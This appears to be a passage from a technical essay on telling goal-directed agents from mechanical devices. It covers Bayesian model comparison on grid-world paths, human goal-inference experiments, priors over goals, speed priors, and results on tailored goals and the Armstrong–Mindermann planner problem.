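Even with the switching prior, some erratic paths don't look like an agent's. Each change of goal lowers the path's log probability by at least ln 4, as much as guessing one move at random, and later changes lower it more. Assuming a change therefore improves the fit only if the new goal then predicts several moves well. If the triangle seemed to change its goal at every step, the agent mixture would predict its path worse than random guessing would.

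The same calculation can also give the probability of each goal at each step of the path. From about step 3, the triangle seems not to be heading for the magenta balloon, and this becomes clearer at step 10, when it enters a corridor. The observer still can't tell which of the other three balloons is its goal. After the triangle turns away from the blue balloon, its goal stays uncertain until it passes the entrance to the middle corridor, when green becomes clearly the most probable.

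The switching prior does not combine well with the exact average over the error rate ε, so Orseau and colleagues approximated that average using 50 evenly spaced values of ε between 0 and 1. This takes about 50 times as much computation, and they warn that the approximation may get worse after a few hundred steps.

They used the switching prior only for this path, saying that it makes little difference on the others. The limit on the prior's penalty, ln(t+1), supports this. On the direct path, for example, the penalty would take more than 900 steps to cancel the agent's lead of 6.85. A stronger objection is that they allowed only the agent to switch. A device that could change its table of reactions halfway might also have scored better, though it would have had to improve by over 34 units to match the agent.

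### Random moves and the missing third option

In the last path, the triangle takes 100 uniformly random steps. The device mixture scores 141.64 and the agent mixture 144.11, so the posterior is 0.92 for "device" and 0.08 for "agent".

Guessing uniformly among the four moves predicts the path better than either mixture. Over 100 moves, its negative log-probability is 100 × ln 4, or 138.63. But the counts of contexts and actions printed in the paper add up to 99 moves, and they reproduce the device mixture's 141.64 exactly. For 99 moves, guessing gives 137.24, which makes the comparison slightly worse for the mixtures. On that count, the path is about 80 times more probable under guessing than under the device mixture, and nearly 1,000 times more probable than under the agent mixture.

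The test can't show this, because it assumes that one of the two mixtures produced the path. If an observer added "moves at random" as a third hypothesis and gave each a prior of one third, the posterior would be about 0.987 for random moves, 0.012 for "device" and 0.001 for "agent".

In a sense, both mixtures already contain the random triangle. A device may give all four actions equal probability in every context. When one action is best, an agent with ε = 0.75 takes each of the four actions a quarter of the time, so its goal makes no difference to what it does. When two actions tie for best, ε = 0.5 has the same effect. Orseau and colleagues found that the best error rate for the random path was about 0.6, which lies between those two values.

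The triangle's moves contain no pattern to learn, and the mixtures differ in how much probability they lose before their predictions reflect this. The device mixture has to adjust separately in each of the eight contexts that the triangle visited, while the agent mixture averages over goals and error rates, most of which fit badly. The 0.92 arises because the device mixture loses slightly less, so it isn't evidence that the triangle reacts to anything.

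Calling a random mover a "device" is fair if the word just means "not an agent", since a random mover has no goal. But an observer who reads 0.92 as support for a reactive rule would look for a rule that doesn't exist. In a grid world, at least, the observer can avoid this mistake simply by comparing both scores with the score for random guessing before reading the posterior. The device model easily beats guessing on the circles, and the agent model beats it on the roundabout path to the blue balloon. Neither model beats guessing on the random path.

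### How people infer goals in a maze

Orseau and colleagues left open whether people judge such paths in the same way. They wanted a mostly non-anthropocentric definition of agency, so a mismatch with human judgement would not refute it, but they thought the comparison would be informative.

The most similar experiments are older ones by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009). In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, they showed people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and asked what its goal was. They wanted to know whether people infer the goal from the path by assuming that the dot plans well, which is also the principle behind the agent half of the test.

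The maze was a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap in it. In the main experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot moving through the maze. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and people rated how likely each goal was.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. All four assume that the dot usually takes efficient steps but sometimes errs, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones. The models differ in the goals they allow:

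- a single goal that never changes
- a goal that may change after any move, with a fixed probability
- a final goal with a possible subgoal on the way
- a rule of thumb that looks only at the latest move and assumes the dot wants whatever it just moved towards.

People judge the dot's goal from its whole path, so a gap in the wall changes their judgements. Suppose the dot goes around the wall and then turns towards B. If the wall is solid, the dot had to go around, and people consider A and B about equally likely until it turns. If the wall has a gap, a dot that wanted B would have gone straight through, so people consider B unlikely until the dot turns towards it, and then they quickly change their minds. The changing-goal model gives the same pattern because it infers that the dot had a different goal at first. A fixed-goal model can explain the detour only as an error.

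In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched a dot travel to its goal up to four times and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
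| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb's correlation of 0.96 in the first column is weak evidence for it. On most paths, the latest move points to the same goal as the whole history does, so almost any sensible model correlates well with people's ratings. The evidence against the rule comes mainly from a few animations in which the latest moves fit A and B equally well, but the dot had earlier ignored a gap that led to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule predicted about equal ratings.

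The third experiment distinguishes the models more clearly. Some dots made a detour through the same square from several starting points, and people expected them to go through it again from a new one. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. The changing-goal model attributes each detour to a random change of goal, so it predicts more detours but not the same one. Only the subgoal model predicts, as people did, that the dot will go through that square again.

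Allowing subgoals could easily lead to overfitting, since a long enough list of them will fit any path. Bayes' rule limits this just as it limits goal changes in the grid world. A subgoal makes the observed detour more probable, but a more complex goal has a lower prior. Adding a subgoal is therefore justified when a large detour recurs from several starting points, but not when there is only one small deviation.

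Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable all the paths in each experiment were under each model as a whole, which is the counterpart of M_g in the agent-device test. The changing-goal model made the paths most probable in the experiments on current and earlier goals, and the subgoal model did so in the experiment on new routes. In each case, the same model also matched people's judgements best. People seem to choose the kind of goal that suits the behaviour, as well as the particular goal.

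None of this tests whether people can tell an agent from a device. Before the animations started, the experimenters told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. In the main experiment, they added that each alien was moving towards a goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they built the same assumption into their models. They describe an extension they were then working on, which would first classify motion as intentional, inanimate, or animate but non-intentional, and then look for a specific explanation within that class. Orseau and colleagues later built something similar, with two classes instead of three.

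### Goals in a world with physics

A triangle in a grid either moves or doesn't, whereas real bodies push, collide and get stuck, and some are too weak for what they are trying to do. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the same approach to a world where bodies behave this way. Its animations come from a collection of 500 that *PHASE* (2021) first described. Each shows two trapezoids moving on a flat surface with walls, coloured corner squares and round objects that they can sometimes drag. The trapezoids differ in size and strength, and they can see only part of the scene.

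SIMPLE, the model of Ying and colleagues, starts with a hypothesis about what each trapezoid wants, how the two feel about each other and how strong each one is. It plans their actions under that hypothesis, runs the plans through a physics engine and compares the result with the real animation. A hypothesis is less probable the further the simulated movements are from the observed ones. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the model keeps 15 hypotheses at a time and revises them over six rounds, concentrating on stretches where the simulation didn't match the animation.

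Two hundred people judged 100 of the animations. For each trapezoid, they picked one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue object to the red corner, and then said whether the pair were friendly, neutral or hostile. They picked the right goal 78% of the time and the right relationship 89% of the time. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the spread of people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. None of the alternative models reached 0.6. These included a version without physics, a neural network trained on such animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced.

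When the two trapezoids had unrelated goals, the version without physics usually classified their relationship correctly as neutral, but it identified their goals only 35% of the time. The simulation helps because it is easier to judge whether a trapezoid is trying to move an object to a corner if you know whether it is strong enough to do so.

SIMPLE had trouble with tugs-of-war, in which both trapezoids pull the same object towards different corners. It identified 59% of those goals correctly, compared with 76% for people, and often inferred that one trapezoid only wanted to thwart the other. Once the two are pulling against each other, their movements reveal little about where either wants to go, and what they did beforehand is more informative.

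This study doesn't test the agent-or-object judgement either. The trapezoids are always agents, the circles are always objects, and people chose from a list of answers that contained only goals.

### Is it an agent at all?

A few other studies come closer to that question. *Mental inference* treats recognising different kinds of mind as a choice between models, and reports that people can tell from a few seconds of animation what a moving shape can represent. But it doesn't compare minds with mechanisms. In *Bayesian Model of Goal Direction Inference in Animacy Perception from Moving Dots*, Sato and Ueda had people rate how alive, intentional and self-propelled moving dots looked. They hypothesised that people keep estimating the direction of a dot's goal, and that a dot looks more alive when this estimate changes more.

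The most direct test is in *A unified psychological space for human perception of physical and social events* (Shu, Peng and colleagues, 2021). Thirty people watched clips, 1 to 1.5 seconds long, of two dots in a box with one exit. The experimenters asked them to imagine that the clips came from overhead security cameras and to say whether each showed two humans, a human and an object, or two objects. In the clips of humans, a simulated agent tried to leave the box or to block the other dot. In the clips of objects, the dots collided or moved as if joined by an invisible rod, spring or rope.

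People gave the right answer for 49% of the clips with two humans, 62% of those with a human and an object, and 68% of those with two objects. They took agents for objects more often when the agents pushed themselves towards their goals less often. They were also more likely to see two humans when an invisible rod or spring joined two objects than when the objects only collided. An observer who lacks the right device hypothesis can mistake a hidden mechanism for a purpose.

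Shu and colleagues modelled these judgements with one score for how far a dot's motion departs from what physics would predict and another for how well it fits the pursuit of a goal. A classifier that used only these scores correlated with people's answers at 0.787. The agreement between one half of the participants and the other was 0.728, so the model matched people's answers about as well as they matched each other's. When 25 new people had to say which of two dots was the human, they tended to pick the one whose motion fitted a goal better. In the clips that did pair a human with an object, the dot they picked also tended to depart further from physics.

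Unlike the posteriors for "agent" and "device", the two scores don't have to add up to one. A dot that jumps about at random would not move as physics predicts and would not fit any goal, so the scores would distinguish it from both the colliding objects and the agents heading for the exit. In the grid world, the test gives the same dot a 0.92 probability of being a device.

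## How assumptions about possible goals decide the verdict

In the grid-world experiments, the agent mixture included four possible goals, one for each balloon. An observer who knew less about the triangle's possible goals would have to include more of them, and this alone can change the verdict from "agent" to "device".

The ten moves along the straight corridor have a probability of 1/286 under the device mixture and 1/44 under the agent mixture, where the magenta goal has a weight of 1/4. If there were instead N equally likely goals, one at the end of the corridor and the rest behind the triangle, the path's probability under the agent mixture would be about 1/(11N), because the goals behind the triangle add less than 0.1% to this. With 26 goals the two mixtures give the path about the same probability, and with more goals the verdict is "device".

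A mixture's probabilities over all the paths the triangle could take must sum to one. Ten moves in four directions make 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences. Each goal puts a large share of its probability on the few sequences that lead towards it. Adding goals lets the mixture cover more sequences but leaves less probability for each. If the goals covered all of them evenly, each sequence would get about one in a million, the same as under random guessing, so the claim that the triangle has some goal would be hard to refute but would predict almost nothing.

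A single goal can also be too broad. "It wants to avoid walls" fits the path on which the triangle turns right at every wall. But where three of the four moves avoid a wall, this goal gives each of them a probability of only about 1/3, while the rule "turn right" predicts a single move. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly argues that doing well on a narrow goal is better evidence that a system is pursuing it, because a narrow goal is harder to do well on.

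The verdict depends less on the number of goals than on the share of the prior weight that falls on goals the path serves. If ten goals out of a hundred lay at the end of the corridor, the agent mixture would give the path a probability of 1/110, and the verdict would again be "agent". In the corridor, that share has to exceed 1/26 for "agent" to win.

### Equal weights and description lengths

With a longer or more varied path, the verdict can still be "agent" when there are more possible goals. For T moves along a straight corridor, "agent" and "device" tie when there are (T+2)(T+3)/6 equally likely goals, which is 1,751 for a hundred moves. The table gives this number for four paths from the earlier sections, assuming that only the intended goal predicts the path well. The last column converts the number into bits. If a goal of ℓ bits has the weight 2^−ℓ, the verdict is "agent" only if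 ℓ is less than the value in that column.

| Path | Equally likely goals at a tie | Goal length at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps in a straight corridor | 26 | 4.7 bits |
| Ten steps on a staircase | 285 | 8.2 bits |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | about 3,800 | 11.9 bits |
| Roundabout way to the blue balloon | about 390,000 | 18.6 bits |

These figures also depend on the device formula. With the stricter formula that Langosco and colleagues used, the first row would tie at only 4 goals and the second at only 16.

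Equal weights are the simplest choice when the list of goals is finite, but their effect depends on how the observer draws up the list. Suppose a goal can be any set of cells, and the agent stops when it reaches one of them. An agent that walked ten steps down the corridor would have stopped early if its set had included any of the nine cells on the way. Only one set in 512 leaves out all nine, so the share of goals that fit the walk is far below 1/26. Most sets contain about half the cells in the maze, so an agent with such a goal would rarely have to go far.

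Weighting by description length avoids this, because naming one cell takes fewer bits than listing fifty. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a cruder version of the same idea. They count a reward function as simple if it is *sparse*, meaning that it gives rewards in only a few states or for a few transitions between them. They also draw reward functions at random instead of listing goals, compute an optimal policy for each, and mix these policies with others drawn at random. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to "optimal for some reward", the policy's score is p/(1 − p), which equals the odds in the agent-device test with an even prior.

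A side result shows how little a broad prior over goals can predict. In environments with random transitions, the best policies for 10,000 sampled reward functions were spread roughly evenly, and none came up more than three times. Making the rewards sparser didn't change this. If these environments were the size of those in the main experiment, with ten states and four actions, there would be about a million possible policies, and picking a policy uniformly at random 10,000 times would give much the same result. Knowing that a system was optimal for some reward would then be almost no help in predicting what it would do.

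The classifier did better in environments where every action had a fixed result and the system could always stay where it was. In these environments, optimal policies stayed put less often than random ones and tended to visit states from which they could reach more of the other states. The classifier's performance therefore depends on the structure of the environment as well as the prior on goals.

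### The even prior

Orseau and colleagues gave "agent" and "device" equal priors, but changing these priors can have the same effect as changing the number of possible goals. Going from 4 goals to 26 has the same effect on the corridor verdict as keeping 4 goals and lowering the prior for "agent" from 0.5 to 0.13.

An even prior between agents and devices gives each individual goal a far higher probability than each individual device. Each balloon goal starts at 1/8. If the 4^24 tables of reactions share the other half equally, each table starts at about one in 560 trillion.

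An observer could instead give every goal and every table the same probability, and so start with odds of about 70 trillion to 1 against "agent". The evidence from the direct path to the magenta balloon (940 to 1) and the roundabout path to the blue balloon (nearly 100,000 to 1) would be far too weak to overcome those odds. Only the path with changing goals would still count as an agent's, at odds of about 10 to 1.

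That prior isn't good either, because many of the tables differ only in contexts that the triangle never meets, and counting them separately gives devices extra probability for no reason. A prior that divides the probability first between the two kinds of description, then among the hypotheses of each kind, is easier to defend. It is still a choice, and it can decide the verdict when the path is short.

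### Agents rewritten as devices

If the device hypothesis uses Solomonoff's mixture, an agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to describe can be rewritten as a device of about ℓ + c bits, where c is the length of the interpreter that does the planning. This limits the odds for "agent" to 2^c to 1.

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, lowers the weight of the rewritten version by penalising computation. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

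The size of the change depends on how hard the planning is. In a maze of 100 cells, a planner could find the best moves by updating the value of four actions in every cell about 50 times. This takes about 20,000 steps and adds 14 bits to the penalty. A planner that tried every sequence of 20 moves would have to check 4^20 of them, or about a trillion, which adds 40 bits. With a 20-bit interpreter, the highest possible odds for "agent" rise from about a million to 1 to about 17 billion to 1 with the first planner, and to about 10^18 to 1 with the second.

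The speed prior has a weaker prediction guarantee than Solomonoff's mixture, which has a fixed limit on extra loss. Filan and colleagues prove that when their variant of the speed prior predicts a sequence that a program can produce in polynomial time, the number of errors grows at most with the logarithm of the sequence's length. They also show that both the original and their variant can be computed in principle, unlike Solomonoff's mixture. However, the time bounds they prove are at least exponential, and neither version can always be computed in polynomial time.

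### The doubled penalty

Penalising devices for computation creates the opposite problem. An agent description is penalised only for the length of its goal, not for the time it takes to solve the Bellman equation, which works out the value of each action from the values of the actions that can follow it. Orseau and colleagues point out that if any device can be represented as an agent, everything may now look like an agent.

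For example, a device whose program is 50 bits long and runs for about a million (2^20) steps has a complexity of 50 + 20 = 70 bits under the variant that Filan and colleagues study. An observer can also describe the device as an agent with a *tailored goal*, a utility function that gives 1 for each output the program would produce and 0 for any other. (The next section explains why such a goal always exists.) If turning the program into a goal takes another 10 bits, the goal's complexity is 60 bits. The agent description's complexity is then 10 bits lower, so it is favoured by about 1,000 to 1, even though it only copies the device.

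Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. The tailored goal then has a weight of 2^−120, and "device" becomes much more probable than "agent".

An obvious objection is that doubling the penalty is ad hoc. Orseau and colleagues offer it as an example and give no reason for choosing a factor of two. When Xu and Rivera restate the weights, they write 2^−λℓ and leave λ unspecified. A second objection is that the penalty applies to genuine goals as well as tailored ones. On the direct path to the magenta balloon, doubling it would reduce the maximum length of a goal that can still win from 11.9 bits to 5.9.

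A result in the paper by Filan and colleagues may explain the factor of two in the exponent for goals. They show that Schmidhuber's original speed prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ/t, up to a constant factor, so it already counts length twice. If devices get that prior, weighting goals by 2^−2ℓ penalises each bit equally on both sides. Orseau and colleagues cite both papers without saying which version of the speed prior they mean, and the example shows that the choice matters a good deal.

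| Cost in bits | Device | Tailored goal, weight 2^−ℓ | Tailored goal, weight 2^−2ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of Filan and colleagues | 70 | 60 | 120 |
| Schmidhuber's original | 120 | 60 | 120 |

With the original prior, the doubling only makes the tailored goal's penalty equal to the device's. If the program ran for two million steps instead of one million, the goal would again have the smaller penalty. With the newer variant, the doubling keeps the device ahead up to much longer running times, but not in every case. A 10-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps has a penalty of 50 bits as a device, while a tailored goal of 20 bits has a penalty of only 40 after doubling. A short program that computes for a very long time therefore still looks like an agent, whatever it is computing.

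The complaint about genuine goals also depends on the version of the prior. Suppose a system in the 100-cell maze really does follow a planner, with a complicated goal of 50 bits. Under the newer variant, its description as an agent totals 100 bits, because the goal's length is doubled. Rewritten as a device with the 20-bit interpreter, the same system totals 84 bits, 70 for length and 14 for time, so the verdict is "device". In this maze, the verdict would be the same for any goal longer than 34 bits, however well the system pursued it. Under the original prior, the device description totals 2 × 70 + 14 = 154 bits, so the verdict is "agent", by a margin of 54 bits whatever the length of the goal.

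Both problems arise because devices are penalised for computing time and agents only for length. An observer could penalise agents for planning time too, but that time would then appear on both sides and cancel, and the length of the interpreter would again set the limit on the odds. Orseau and colleagues mention another option, a prior that depends on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. The explanation "it wants to win" is easier to use for someone who sees good chess moves at a glance than for a beginner.

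### Goals picked by hand

The grid-world experiments used none of this machinery, and the only possible goals were the four balloons. The balloons are a reasonable choice in a maze that contains little else, but the results show only that the test works when someone has already supplied a short list that includes the right goal, not how an observer could find such a list.

The triangle running in circles is the paper's clearest example of a device, but adding one possible goal changes the verdict to "agent". The device mixture gives the triangle's 25 moves a negative log likelihood of 18.08. Suppose the observer adds a fifth goal, "keep going round this block", for which each move is the only best one. The corresponding total for this goal is 4.87, made up of ln 26 = 3.26 for the unknown error rate and ln 5 = 1.61 for being one of five goals. The odds are then over 500,000 to 1 in favour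 of an agent.

The verdict therefore depends on whether this goal belongs on the list. Weighting goals by description length gives a partial answer. If the goal takes 22 bits or more to write down, its weight is low enough for the verdict to be "device", and with the doubled penalty 11 bits are enough. But an observer would have to choose the description language before knowing which goals have short descriptions in it.

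*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied a task where there are too many possible goals to list by hand. People watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed what word the person was spelling. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words. The prior was based on how often each word occurs in English, so it relied on knowledge of what people tend to spell.

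Their model uses the letters already stacked to propose words that would complete them, rather than going through the whole list. It then works out whether someone who wanted that word would have made these moves. If an "i" goes on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink". If a "t" then goes on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the person would have to take the "t" off again to use the "p".

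A goal chosen to fit the behaviour will fit it, so the model corrects for this by dividing each goal's weight by the probability of having proposed it. Suppose "pink" has a prior of 1/500, but the stacked letters lead the model to propose it one time in five. Each proposal then counts for only 1/100 of the goal's likelihood, so on average "pink" contributes 1/500 of its likelihood, in line with its prior. Averaged over many proposals, the weights estimate the total probability of the behaviour under all the goals, which is the M_g used in the agent-device test. An experimenter who looks at a path, thinks of a goal and gives it a weight of one fifth does not make this correction.

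The model matched the guesses of a hundred people slightly better than exact inference over every word did, scoring 0.33 to 0.36 against 0.31 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. It matched their guesses best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. But everyone knew in advance that the goal was an English word. For an unfamiliar system, there is no list of possible goals and no record of how common each one is.

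### A goal that every action satisfies

A rich enough list of goals will include trivial ones. The extreme case is a constant utility function, which gives every history the same score. Every policy is optimal under this function, so it may seem to predict any behaviour perfectly and win every comparison.

A constant reward causes trouble in inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule it out, because every policy is equally good under it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to avoid it by adding constraints, or an objective that favours rewards on which the demonstrators do much better than a poor baseline policy. Under a constant reward, the demonstrators and the baseline earn the same.

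Those methods look for rewards that are compatible with the behaviour, whereas the agent-device test measures how probable each goal makes the behaviour. A constant goal is compatible with any behaviour, but it does badly on the test because it predicts actions no better than chance. All four actions tie for best at every step, so Orseau and colleagues' rule for ties gives each a probability of 1/4.

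A constant goal could predict behaviour perfectly only if another part of the model supplied all the information about that behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the way a person turns rewards into actions as a second unknown, called the planner. In one example, it pairs a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Orseau and colleagues exclude this possibility because their agents always take a best action, apart from random errors.

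Adding a constant goal to the four balloons therefore changes little on most paths. It lowers each balloon's weight from 1/4 to 1/5, which raises the score by 0.22. On the circles, the five-goal mixture scores 25 × ln 4 + ln 5 = 36.27, still far worse than the device mixture's 18.08.

Random behaviour is the exception, because nothing predicts it better than chance. Over 100 random moves, the constant goal's score is 138.63 + ln 5 = 140.24, which is lower, and therefore better, than the device mixture's 141.64. The verdict therefore changes from 0.92 for "device" to about 0.80 for "agent". (If the path had 99 moves, as the paper's counts suggest, the probability of "agent" would be about 0.94.) Nearly all of that probability belongs to the constant goal, which describes an agent indifferent to what happens.

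This result depends on how the formula treats a constant goal, under which no move can be a mistake. Applied literally, the average over error rates still gives every total from 0 to 100 mistakes the same probability. This adds ln 101 = 4.62 to the goal's negative log probability, raising it to 144.86, and changes the verdict back to "device", with probability about 0.90. It is better to give each action probability 1/4, because the literal reading assigns probability to mistakes that can't happen.

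Goals that are constant except in one cell vary more in how well they predict behaviour. If the exceptional cell is worse than the rest, the agent avoids it and is indifferent about everything else, so the goal predicts better than chance only when the triangle is next to that cell. If the cell is better than the rest, the agent heads for it, and the goal predicts a path as well as a balloon does.

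If shorter descriptions get higher weights, a constant goal, which values every outcome equally, would have one of the highest. But a device that picks its moves at random also has a short description. On a long random path, these two hypotheses would come to dominate their respective mixtures, and the verdict would depend on which takes fewer bits to describe in the chosen language.

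## Why any fixed behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal

A constant goal is compatible with every behaviour because it predicts nothing. A tailored goal rewards exactly what the system does, so it predicts the system's behaviour completely. Such a goal exists for any system that follows a fixed rule, however mechanical. The same observation appears in debates about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, for example, discusses an argument by Rohin Shah that starts from the observation that even a creature that only twitches maximises the utility function that rewards those twitches.

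Two results state the observation precisely. The observer is free to choose what the system believes and wants in the first, and how the system gets from its goal to its actions in the second.

### Transducers and teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues model a system as a *transducer*, which has a probability for each possible output. After giving an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer with its own probabilities for the next output, and so on without end. This is equivalent to giving the probability of every output sequence for every input sequence, where no output depends on later inputs. The definition leaves out the system's internal workings, so it covers both devices and agents.

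Here the observer is assumed to know the whole transducer, and therefore what the triangle would do after any history of inputs, over any number of trials. The observer in the Bayesian test has only a single trajectory. If the better-informed observer can't tell an agent from a device, the reason is not a shortage of data.

The observer treats the system as an agent by attributing a *teleo-environment* to it. This is a second transducer, which takes the system's outputs as its inputs. At each step it returns an input for the system and a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. The goal attributed to the system is to maximise the probability of at least one success.

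A teleo-environment therefore combines what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings with what it supposedly wants, and those beliefs don't have to match the real surroundings. In the maze experiments, Orseau and colleagues took the map as given and varied only the goal. With a teleo-environment, the observer could also suppose that the triangle believes in corridors that don't exist.

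### Doom after any departure

A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one there, so anyone who knows the goal and beliefs can work out the behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that some teleo-environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

Suppose a triangle follows a fixed table of reactions without error. Its teleo-environment sends it random inputs, all equally likely, and success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the triangle follows the table. If it ever departs from the table, success never occurs again, a state that McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment.

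If the triangle follows its table, the probability that it has had no success after n steps is (1/4)^n. This shrinks towards zero, so the triangle eventually succeeds with probability 1. Another policy might differ from the table only in its third move after one particular pair of inputs. With six kinds of cell, those two inputs come up with probability 1/36, and the probability of no success in the first three steps is 1/64. This policy therefore has probability 1/2304 of ending in doom without ever succeeding. Every policy other than the table has some such chance of failure, however small, so only the table is certain to succeed.

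The random inputs and the uncertain success are both necessary, because several policies would tie if either were missing. If one kind of cell never appeared, the triangle's reaction to it would make no difference, and if success were certain at the first step, nothing the triangle did later would matter.

The other half of the proof shows that no teleo-environment specifies a policy that involves chance. Suppose the triangle tosses a coin at a junction. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going left there and always going right. If one direction has a higher probability of success, always taking it beats tossing the coin, and if the two are equal, all three policies tie.

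The theorem therefore leaves an observer only determinism to look for, which is a poor way to tell agents from devices. A clockwork toy that never varies is deterministic, while the ε-greedy agents of Orseau and colleagues are not whenever ε is above zero and they have another action to choose.

Systems that behave randomly can still have trivial goals, since a teleo-environment where success is impossible works like a constant goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar problem for measures that compare a system's behaviour with the best way of reaching a goal. Under these measures, any system counts as directed towards cheese if there is no cheese. A stone that can't move also counts, because it does as well as it possibly could at reaching cheese.

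Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as inputs arrive does not exclude such artificial attributions, because a tailored teleo-environment meets this requirement as easily as a natural one. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after each step is optimal for an updated version, and the update closely resembles Bayes' rule. McGregor and colleagues call this update *value-laden filtering*, because it also assumes that success has not yet happened, even when it has. A system that can't tell whether it has succeeded should act as though it hasn't, since its actions matter only if it hasn't.

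The theorem compares a policy with all others, and it can fail if the observer compares only policies with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a standard puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember passing any. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off stays on the motorway. A driver who tosses a coin at every exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is better than any other policy without memory, so a random policy is uniquely optimal here. McGregor and colleagues suspect such limits may help explain why some attributions are more natural than others, though they have only begun to study these limits.

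*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* constructs, for any computable policy, a *dogmatic prior* that can keep AIXI following that policy. The prior gives a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives no reward ever again after any departure. AIXI can't find out whether this penalty is real without departing from the policy, because until then the environment looks the same as a harmless one. The construction changes AIXI's beliefs but not its reward, so here a tailored belief produces behaviour that a tailored goal could also produce.

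### Planners that fit any goal

The same freedom remains when the environment is known and only the goal is in question. Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner* as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of a person's rationality and biases. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, which is deterministic. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

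For every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner returns that policy whatever the reward function is. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

They single out three pairs that are compatible with any observed policy but tell the observer nothing useful:

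- An *indifferent planner*, which ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero for everything.
- A *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for each action in the observed policy and 0 for any other.
- An *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for each action in the observed policy and 0 for any other.

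If the triangle turns left at a junction, the first pair gives no reason for the turn, because its planner just contains the instruction "left". In the second pair, left is the only move with a reward. In the third pair, left is the only move with a penalty, and the planner chooses penalised moves.

The indifferent planner is a device, because it contains the mapping from inputs to outputs and its zero reward has no effect on its behaviour. The greedy planner with its tailored goal produces the same behaviour, but the mapping is now in the goal, so the system counts as an agent. Under these two descriptions, whether the system is an agent or a device depends only on where the observer puts the mapping.

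The agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues can express the third pair, since their error rate ε may be as high as 1. Suppose the goal rewards every move except the one in the triangle's table. At each step, three moves tie for best and the triangle always makes the fourth. Over T steps, the formula gives this reversed goal a likelihood of 1/(T+1), the same as the tailored goal. We therefore can't tell from the triangle's moves whether it is pursuing the tailored goal without error or the reversed goal with an error at every step.

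An observer can replace a sensible goal with its opposite in the same way. Someone who spends every weekend helping a neighbour might want to help and plan competently, or might want to do harm and choose the worst possible means every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that negating both the planner and the reward function always leaves the policy unchanged. Both explanations fit everything the person would ever do, but anyone trying to satisfy the person's wishes would draw opposite conclusions from them.

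### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which here means preferring the simplest compatible pair, does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing.

First, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") turns any such pair into the policy. Second, another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. "Return this policy whatever the reward" gives the indifferent planner, and "reward whatever this policy does" gives the tailored goal. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing a sensible pair also takes only a short instruction.

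How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if building the degenerate and reversed pairs from any other compatible pair never adds more than c bits. Not every language qualifies for a small c. They mention one in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormously long program. Most people would reject that language as rigged, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

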